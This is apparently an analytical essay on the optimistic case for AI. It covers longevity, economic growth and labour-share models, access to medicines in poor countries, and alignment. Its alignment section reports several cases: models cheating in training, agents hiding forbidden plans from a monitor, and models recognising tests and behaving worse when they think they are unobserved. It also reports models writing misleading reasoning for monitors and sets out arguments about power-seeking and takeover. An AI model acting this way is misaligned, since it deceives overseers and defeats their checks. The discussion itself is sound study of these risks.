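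Olshansky's reputation is at stake in the 1990 prediction, and he has ties to people who want more money for research on ageing. He recently sat on the board of the American Federation for Aging Research, which paid to make the 2024 paper free to read, according to the federation.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that human life expectancy is close to a limit. The study covers 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. In the tenth of regions with the longest lives, men still gained 77 days of life expectancy a year in the 2010s, compared with 90 in the 1990s. In the tenth with the shortest lives, the yearly gain for men fell from 129 days to 59. Most of the slowdown therefore seems to come from regions that are falling behind, and it is closely linked to deaths between the ages of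 55 and 74, which are often preventable.

This is a good reply to the claim of a limit, but it gives little support to a life expectancy of 150. At the pace of the best regions in the 2010s, a century of progress would add about 21 years to men's life expectancy and 12 to women's. Fitting that century into a decade, as Amodei expects AI to do, would bring life expectancy to around 100. Reaching 150 would take discoveries that a century of ordinary progress would not produce.

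The demographers' forecast doesn't rule that out. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, points out in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* that past data reflect how long people live with current medicine, so they cannot show whether a new kind would break the limit. Olshansky makes the same exception in his conclusion. He and Amodei agree that very long lives require treatments for ageing, but disagree about how likely those treatments are.

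People alive today might not need a complete treatment for ageing immediately. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004), who has spent much of his career raising money for such research, argues that medicine only has to improve faster than people age. Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each year of age, so death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year to cancel this out. In rich countries they have fallen by perhaps 1 or 2% a year over the long run. A tenfold acceleration would be enough, but only while it lasted.

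### Why ageing is slow to test

A mouse experiment on lifespan takes about three years, but the same experiment in people would take decades. Trials in old people are quicker but need to be very large, because few participants die during the trial. About 6% of Americans aged 70 die within three years. A three-year trial would need roughly 12,000 people of that age to have a good chance of detecting the effect of a drug that cut the death rate by a fifth.

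A drug that slows ageing would lower the death rate only slightly at first. If it made the death rate double every 16 years instead of every eight, the rate would be 8% lower than without the drug after two years and 29% lower after eight. A short trial could easily miss a drug that would eventually add decades to people's lives. Researchers can save some time by counting new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia as well as deaths, since new cases are more common than deaths.

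A valid surrogate endpoint for ageing would save far more. Several research groups have built "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from blood tests or chemical marks on DNA. But there is still no precise, generally accepted definition of biological age, according to *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components*. A reduction in the age a clock estimates would also have to predict less disease and a longer life. Tracking age isn't enough, since grey hair also tracks age and dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer.

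With such a measure, a trial could take a year instead of 20. Researchers could then test a drug, learn from the result and try a better one several times within a decade, which is the "faster iteration loop" that Amodei says drugs against ageing need. The most convincing way to validate a clock is to use a treatment already known to slow human ageing, but nobody has one. Researchers could start with stored blood from old trials of drugs that reduced deaths, such as statins. A clock that passed this test might still mislead them about a treatment that works very differently, such as reprogramming.

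## Economic growth and who would share in it

The fifth premise of the optimistic case is that AI's benefits, such as a treatment for ageing, reach poor people and poor countries as well as rich ones. Fast economic growth would make that easier, because richer people and governments can afford more. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling roughly every 35 years.

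Forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth vary enormously. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with people who think world growth could exceed 30% a year. An economy growing 30% a year doubles about every two years and eight months. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that Amodei has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

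### How growth could become explosive

Adding machines to an economy normally brings smaller and smaller gains. A second computer helps an office worker much less than the first, because the same person has to operate both. If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Growth would then follow a simple rule:

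growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the United States invests 20% of its output, owns capital worth 2.5 times a year's output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Benjamin Jones of Northwestern, who built the model of research bottlenecks described earlier.) Each dollar of capital therefore produces $0.40 of output a year, and a fully automated economy would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better technology doubled what each machine produces, growth would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.05, or 11%. Growth is called explosive when its rate keeps rising like this, as it would here with every further improvement in technology.

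AI could also supply the better technology. Today new ideas come mostly from human researchers, whose number grows slowly. If AI did the research, a richer economy could buy more computing power for AI to find better designs for machines, which would make the economy richer still. This loop doesn't have to accelerate, because ideas may get harder to find. Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model with innocent-looking assumptions easily produces explosive growth, but they doubt that those assumptions hold in practice.

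### Weak links

Earlier technologies automated a lot of work without raising growth for long. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during those 150 years of 2% growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses a recent essay in which Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones attributes this gap to weak links, the steps that nobody can speed up and that limit the output of the whole process. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

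When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, output behaves roughly like the harmonic mean in Benjamin Jones's model of research, with each task weighted by its share of the economy:

output = 1 / (s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + s₃/a₃ + …)

Here s is each task's share of GDP today, and a is how productive the economy is at that task compared with today. At present every a is 1 and the shares add up to 1, so output is 1. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If it became infinitely productive, its term would shrink to zero and output would rise to 1/0.98, or about 1.02, making the country about 2% richer.

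The formula above assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Economists use σ to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, production needs every task in fixed proportions. For any σ below 1, making a share s of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how strongly this multiple depends on σ.

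| What becomes infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times today's | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They argue that it can't be higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, which most of the studies they cite put between 0.3 and 0.7. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously, which is what a low σ predicts. But this evidence comes from machines that did a narrow range of tasks, and AI that could do most jobs might face fewer limits.

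The table also counts everyone whose work AI takes over as idle. Cognitive labour is about half of all labour, so if those people moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, each job would have twice as many workers. At σ = 0.5, output would then double instead of rising by half. But programmers would need time to retrain as electricians, for example, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the truth in the first few years.

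### Jones and Tonetti's projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti first fit their model to data on the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics don't record how much work machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks and estimate what share was automated in each decade. The estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from shifting tasks from people to machines, which were improving faster. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

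Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1 points. They also chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, largely by introspection.

The model then projects future growth, with automation producing ideas and ideas producing more automation. In the central simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and income per person in 2040 is only about 4% higher than if growth had stayed constant, equivalent to two extra years of ordinary growth. In a February abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output is 19% higher by 2060, but the March draft lowers this to 13%.

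In the fastest scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the version Jones presented in May, compared with nearly 10% in the March draft. In the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Since income can't actually become infinite, this result mainly means that some limit outside the model would take over before then.

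Charles Jones expects an outcome somewhere between explosive growth and business as usual. He has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, 2026. According to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay, the company approached him after the essay was in proof. He therefore made his slow projection before he had the job, and an AI company would have had little reason to pay for it.

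### Whether AI would automate the weak links sooner

The model treats ideas as a single pool that improves every task in a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Charles Jones's own reasoning supports this, since he argues that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. But the rewards for automating such tasks have long been high, and automation can still take decades. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after vehicles completed a desert race in 2005.

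Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow as fast as companies build data centres. In the model, the slow growth of human labour is what mainly limits economic growth, and digital workers would ease that limit directly, but only for work done on a computer. Several of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades are physical, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

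The blog Bayesian Investor argues that robots will do that physical work too. It forecasts robots with the general abilities of a typical human worker by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy, which an economy can expand faster than its population. The blog also notes that the historical data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the recent progress in AI.

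If the robots do arrive that soon, manufacturing them could be quick. Factories that built a million in 2031 and doubled their output every year would have built 127 million by the end of 2037, about three-quarters as many robots as the United States has workers. So the dispute is mostly about when capable robots appear. The critics' evidence on this is thinner, because it consists largely of some demonstrations of dexterity and rapid progress on cognitive tasks such as mathematics, which doesn't show that a machine can safely do physical work such as lifting a frightened patient.

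Moll and Imas describe other obstacles to growth that would remain even with very capable AI. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their income on things that machines don't fully produce, such as a meal with a human host or a house in a good location. The automated part of the economy could then grow explosively while making up a shrinking share of total spending. People also need to be able to buy the extra output, and AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy some of it.

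They suggest thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich. The pair have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. This is fairly safe, since even someone who expects 10% growth could take the same side. Imas recently joined Google, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, so doubts about double-digit growth also come from inside the industry.

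### Growth and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at a 4.3% pace in the third quarter, partly because of business investment in the AI build-out, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's March draft begins at 4.2% growth and passes 6% by 2030, so a single quarter at 4.3% might look like its start.

Productivity figures suggest that AI is not yet doing much of the economy's work. If it were, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In the third quarter it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Building data centres adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the AI they run later makes anyone more productive.

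In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find that AI has had small effects on productivity and jobs so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists did most of this work by June, before the year's strongest models came out, so it is better evidence of how slowly companies adopt AI than of what the newest systems could do.

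### Labour's share of income

Most people benefit from economic growth through their pay. In the United States, about 60 cents of each dollar of income goes to workers and 40 cents to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Automation moves tasks from workers to capital, which can also shift income from workers to the owners of that capital.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would happen in three scenarios by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Its five authors all work on economics for Anthropic, which published the paper two months before selling shares to the public.

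| US economy in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of GDP | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
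| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32.4% larger than it would be without AI, but workers get 45.2% of it instead of about 60%. These two effects nearly cancel out (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60), so workers as a group gain almost nothing from the fastest growth in history. Wages for cognitive work end up 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 33.6% higher because people who do what AI can't become relatively scarce.

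The average wage depends heavily on how fast the economy can add machines and data centres. In the extreme scenario it ends up 9.7% higher than without AI, but if capital expands more slowly, it ends up 9.2% lower. The model also leaves out advances in robots, which could threaten the 33.6% gain. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it ignores whether anyone can afford to buy the extra output. On the other side, more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

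In the longer run, weak links protect wages as well as limiting growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital receives all income if machines eventually do every task. But if people must always do even 3% of tasks, labour eventually receives nearly all income, because machines become abundant while people stay scarce. Growth then falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. Optimists who expect explosive growth therefore can't also count on wages to spread the gains.

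Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the first year they fall below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The 60% in the table is a different measure. Labour's share was falling for decades before language models existed, so the new low is weak evidence that AI is to blame.

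### Incomes paid from taxes

Taxes could spread the gains from AI if wages don't. Amodei worries about an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and proposes wage insurance and incentives for companies to keep staff. If job losses are large and permanent, he suggests a universal basic income, which could be funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic's policy framework, published alongside his essay, adds public investment funds and ways of giving people company shares. Some of these taxes would fall on Amodei and his company, so he is arguing against his immediate financial interest, although a popular plan for sharing the gains might make the public more willing to accept AI.

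Compensating cognitive workers for lost income looks affordable. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep these workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Capital income is 54.8% of GDP in that scenario, so an extra tax of about 16% on it (9/54.8) would raise the money. Owners of capital would still have about 50% more than without AI, provided the tax didn't drive investment away.

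Getting governments to do it is harder. The 9% is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for a transfer that large in response to a new technology. When American factory workers lost their jobs to Chinese imports, the country could have afforded to compensate them but mostly didn't. People whose labour nobody needs might also have less influence over such decisions than workers who can strike.

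National taxes also do little to share gains across borders. An American basic income would not help an office worker in Manila who loses a job to an American AI model, and the Philippine government has no easy way to tax the company that owns the model.

### HIV drugs and the delay in reaching poor countries

GDP doesn't measure some of what the optimists care about most. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than AI's whole effect on economic growth. Whether people in poor countries would gain those decades depends on what happens after a treatment exists, and the history of HIV drugs shows how long a treatment can take to reach them.

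In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could turn HIV from a nearly always fatal disease into a manageable one. The treatment cost $10,000 or more per patient per year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. Rich countries then began paying for treatment on a large scale, through the Global Fund from 2002 and the American programme PEPFAR from 2003. Worldwide deaths from AIDS kept rising until about 2004, eight years after the breakthrough. By the end of 2006 only a little over a quarter of the people in poorer countries who needed the drugs were taking them.

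The price fell by more than 95% because campaigners and generic manufacturers challenged the companies that held the patents, not because of any new science. Even cheap drugs don't help if a government refuses them. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the government delayed treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

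The world has since become better at this. More than 30 million people now take HIV drugs. In 2025 American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV that costs about $28,000 a year in the United States. Within months, generic manufacturers agreed to supply it for about $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027. If that works, the delay will be about two years. But much of the money for HIV treatment comes from foreign aid, which the United States cut sharply in 2025.

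Amodei is less confident about poor countries than about biology, and the history of HIV treatment supports his caution. He guesses that half of the health benefits might reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, but even that would be faster than the rollout of HIV treatment in its first decade. AI could help by designing drugs that are cheap to make and don't need refrigeration, or by planning deliveries. It would help less with patents, aid budgets or a president who rejects the science.

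Faster growth in poor countries would reduce their dependence on aid. Amodei's dream scenario of 20% annual growth would multiply a country's output about sixfold in a decade (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). China averaged about 10% a year during its fastest period of growth.

### Living well without needed work

Even if the incomes and the medicines reached everyone, people might still be unhappy in a world that didn't need their work. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines that technology can do everything better than people can and that politics has gone well. The larger problem he considers, beyond the loss of paid jobs, is that many leisure activities would lose their point too. People would have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could give them the knowledge directly, and a robot might be better than parents at bringing up their children.

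Bostrom answers that much would still be worth having, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also invent purposes, as they do in games like golf, where the goal is to get the ball into the hole with a club rather than by hand. Other purposes would already exist, such as going to a friend's wedding because the friend wants you there, which a robot couldn't do for you.

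Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, is more worried about what else people lose when jobs disappear. She works at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and promotes an alternative to GDP, so she has a professional interest in the flaws of output as a measure. She argues that an economy can produce more while people lose meaning, trust and control over their lives. Besides pay, work gives people a structure for the day, an identity, company, status and bargaining power. Games can replace several of these, but probably not bargaining power, because refusing to play inconveniences nobody.

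The classic evidence for Ruan's side comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and colleagues found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books, although they had far more time to read. But they had lost most of their income and badly wanted their jobs back. Lottery winners are a better test of having money without needing to work. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Most winners kept working, though, and their country still needed workers.

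Amodei expects people to find meaning even as jobs disappear. He thinks governments can't provide that meaning, but can give people time to look for it by slowing job losses and supporting incomes.

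## The assumption that AI will do what people intend

The cures, growth and incomes described so far all depend on AI doing what people intend, which is the second premise of the optimistic case. The largest benefits depend on this premise most, because they come from letting AI work without close supervision.

### Benefits that depend on alignment

People could check only a small part of what millions of copies of powerful AI did. If they insisted on checking everything, checking would limit how fast the work could go. For example, if checking a piece of research took a tenth as long as doing it used to take, research could go at most ten times faster, and only if human researchers did nothing but check. If checking took half as long, the pace could at most double.

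Without checks, an AI whose goals differed from what people intended could falsify results or use laboratories to pursue its own goals. Explosive growth would give it more opportunities, because machines would be running the factories.

AI can provide some smaller benefits even if it doesn't always do what people intend. A proof that passes the proof checker Lean is correct regardless of the goals of the model that wrote it. AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes, which experimenters can check. A good clinical trial rejects a useless drug whether the AI that designed it was mistaken or dishonest, though it can miss a rare or delayed harm. People also get plenty of use from assistants that flatter them or sometimes cheat at programming tasks. But people could lose these benefits too if an AI took control from them altogether.

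### Reasons to expect success

An older worry was that people would have to spell out an AI's goal exactly and would get it wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which rejected it and explained why. Language models learn from human text, so they pick up what people mean by "cure cancer", including the conditions nobody would think to mention.

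In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Amodei writes that models absorb humanlike characters from the text they are first trained on. He thinks later training mostly selects among those characters rather than creating a new goal. Anthropic therefore trains Claude on a document that describes good values and the reasons for them, instead of relying on a list of rules.

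But knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A fraudster can understand honesty and still deceive people. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence of how a model would act over weeks of unsupervised work.

Another reason for optimism is that developers can find faults in weaker systems and fix them before building stronger ones. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but left cheating possible. Claude cheated, seemed to conclude that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the developers understand the exercises.

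LeCun similarly argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy thinks existential risks offer no second chance. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of AI but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Anthropic could fix the cheating problem because the company noticed it, but Amodei shares some of Yampolskiy's worry. He expects new faults to appear as AI overtakes people, because it will then have more ways to hide what it does.

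### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI could also help with the research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August, had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models. These included deception, flattery, inventing facts and seeking power. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had covered:

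share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. On a further test the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

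For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent.

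The optimistic case depends on weaker AI helping to align stronger AI, and the study includes one early test of this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is impressive, but the two models were close in ability and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

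People already knew how to measure all ten failures. Agents can't optimise against a failure that has no test. Some failures may also appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt much slower. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

The agents also cheated. A monitor, itself Claude Opus 4.8, caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the time an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The rate is low, though the monitor may have missed some cheating, and none of these attempts became a reported method. But the agents understood the rules well enough to plan around them, which supports the objection that understanding isn't enough.

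### The argument that AI would seek power

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". A system can't cure cancer or prove theorems if someone switches it off, and more money and computing power would help it do either. Nearly any goal therefore gives an AI a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it away, even if it has nothing against them.

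In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so they can't choose what the systems end up wanting. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had more children but produced people who invented contraception. They expect that a superintelligence would probably have goals that don't involve humans, and could take the resources humans need. They say developers would get only one attempt, because they would discover a serious mistake only once the system was too powerful to stop. Both men belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence and depends on donors who share its concern.

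Accepting the argument doesn't require being nearly certain of disaster. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, divided it into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones held. The steps were that powerful AI agents become feasible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look useful, that some misaligned ones seek power, that they disempower all of humanity, and that this is a catastrophe:

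0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%.

### Models that recognise tests

Companies test their models before release, but a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

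A clean test result can be almost worthless if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. If it can't recognise tests, it has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 of them (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it recognises 95 of them and behaves perfectly in those, its chance of passing all 100 rises to 77% (0.95⁵). Amodei hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will reveal problems that behavioural tests miss.

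### Whether the argument for power-seeking works

Amodei says the argument that AI will inevitably seek power is vague and conceptual, with many hidden assumptions. He thinks people who don't build AI underestimate how easy it is for "clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong", and says that predictions from first principles about what models learn have repeatedly failed. In particular, he thinks the argument assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, whereas real models have a mixture of humanlike motives.

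Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that AI is complicated but objects that Amodei is appealing to his own authority. If Amodei's laboratory work has taught him why the predictions will fail in humanity's favour, Häggström argues, he owes the public the specifics. This is fair, particularly since Amodei would have to stop building his product if the pessimists were right. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has warned about AI for years, also has a public position to defend, though much less money at stake.

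Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, denies that the argument depends on an AI having a single goal. He says a superintelligence that aims to make both paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that aims to make only paperclips, and that adding another hundred such goals wouldn't help. This addresses the number of goals, but not Amodei's claim that training can also teach a model which methods to use. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow such humanlike complexity and act close to optimally. If he is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but nobody has yet been able to test this.

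David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that the usual argument shows only that power would help an AI achieve its goals. It doesn't show that the AI would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. An AI would be catastrophic only if it cared far too little about disempowering humans, or wanted something else enough to outweigh that concern.

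He accepts that training can go wrong. One AI, rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. But he points out that many such examples come from very simple systems, and argues that broader training should make these errors rarer. He also concludes that theorems about power-seeking don't establish the catastrophic version either.

Thorstad's criticism is convincing against anyone who treats catastrophe as a consequence of intelligence itself. It doesn't show that alignment will succeed, and it mostly doesn't address Amodei's more moderate worry, which is that training produces many strange behaviours and a few of them may be both persistent and destructive. He adds that most companies use similar training methods, so their systems could fail in similar ways, and well-behaved AIs might not be able to contain the others. He is still optimistic that better training,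 interpretability, monitoring and laws can deal with the danger.

### What specialists expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. One version of a question about extinction asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large figures.

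About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, focuses on existential risk, so worried researchers might have been more likely to respond. But Grace explains in *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same median answer of 5%.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from a broader group surveyed in the summer of 2024. Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, a separate category in the analysis.

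O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while Grace puts it at 4%. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4% roughly matches the responses they analysed (4,260 of 99,516 invitations). They also criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of events they have no special ability to predict. That is a good reason to distrust the exact estimates, but the two surveys' results are compatible. Someone can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which seems much more likely.

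Both surveys predate this year's models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives expert forecasts from May and June. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, and 2% if progress is slow. Both figures cover deliberate misuse as well as alignment failure.

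### Doubts inside the companies

Some people who work closely with the technology are more worried. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly supported the concerns of Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others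 want the companies to stop training new models.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But these employees have information outsiders lack, and those who own shares could lose money if releases stop. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

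The companies could keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them for science and other work. Patients might still get new drugs, but a few companies would have abilities that nobody else had. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", since a company's own use can also go wrong.

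## Whether the benefits require superintelligence

Many people who doubt that companies could control a superintelligence also doubt that medicine needs one. They argue that possible cures are a reason to build superintelligence only if less dangerous methods would never find them, or would find them much later. Suppose superintelligence would produce a cure for Alzheimer's in 2040 and slower methods would produce one in 2055. The benefit of superintelligence would then be having the cure 15 years earlier, which could still save millions of lives.

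AI companies usually advertise AI's potential to cure disease. In August 2026, Amodei conceded on social media that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that companies including his own had not yet delivered on their big promises, according to Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon*.

### Less dangerous routes to cures

One alternative to superintelligence is to build more specialised systems like AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of molecules. Hassabis has some sympathy for this approach. In a 2025 interview with The Guardian, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) reprinted, he said he would have preferred to leave AI "in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold".

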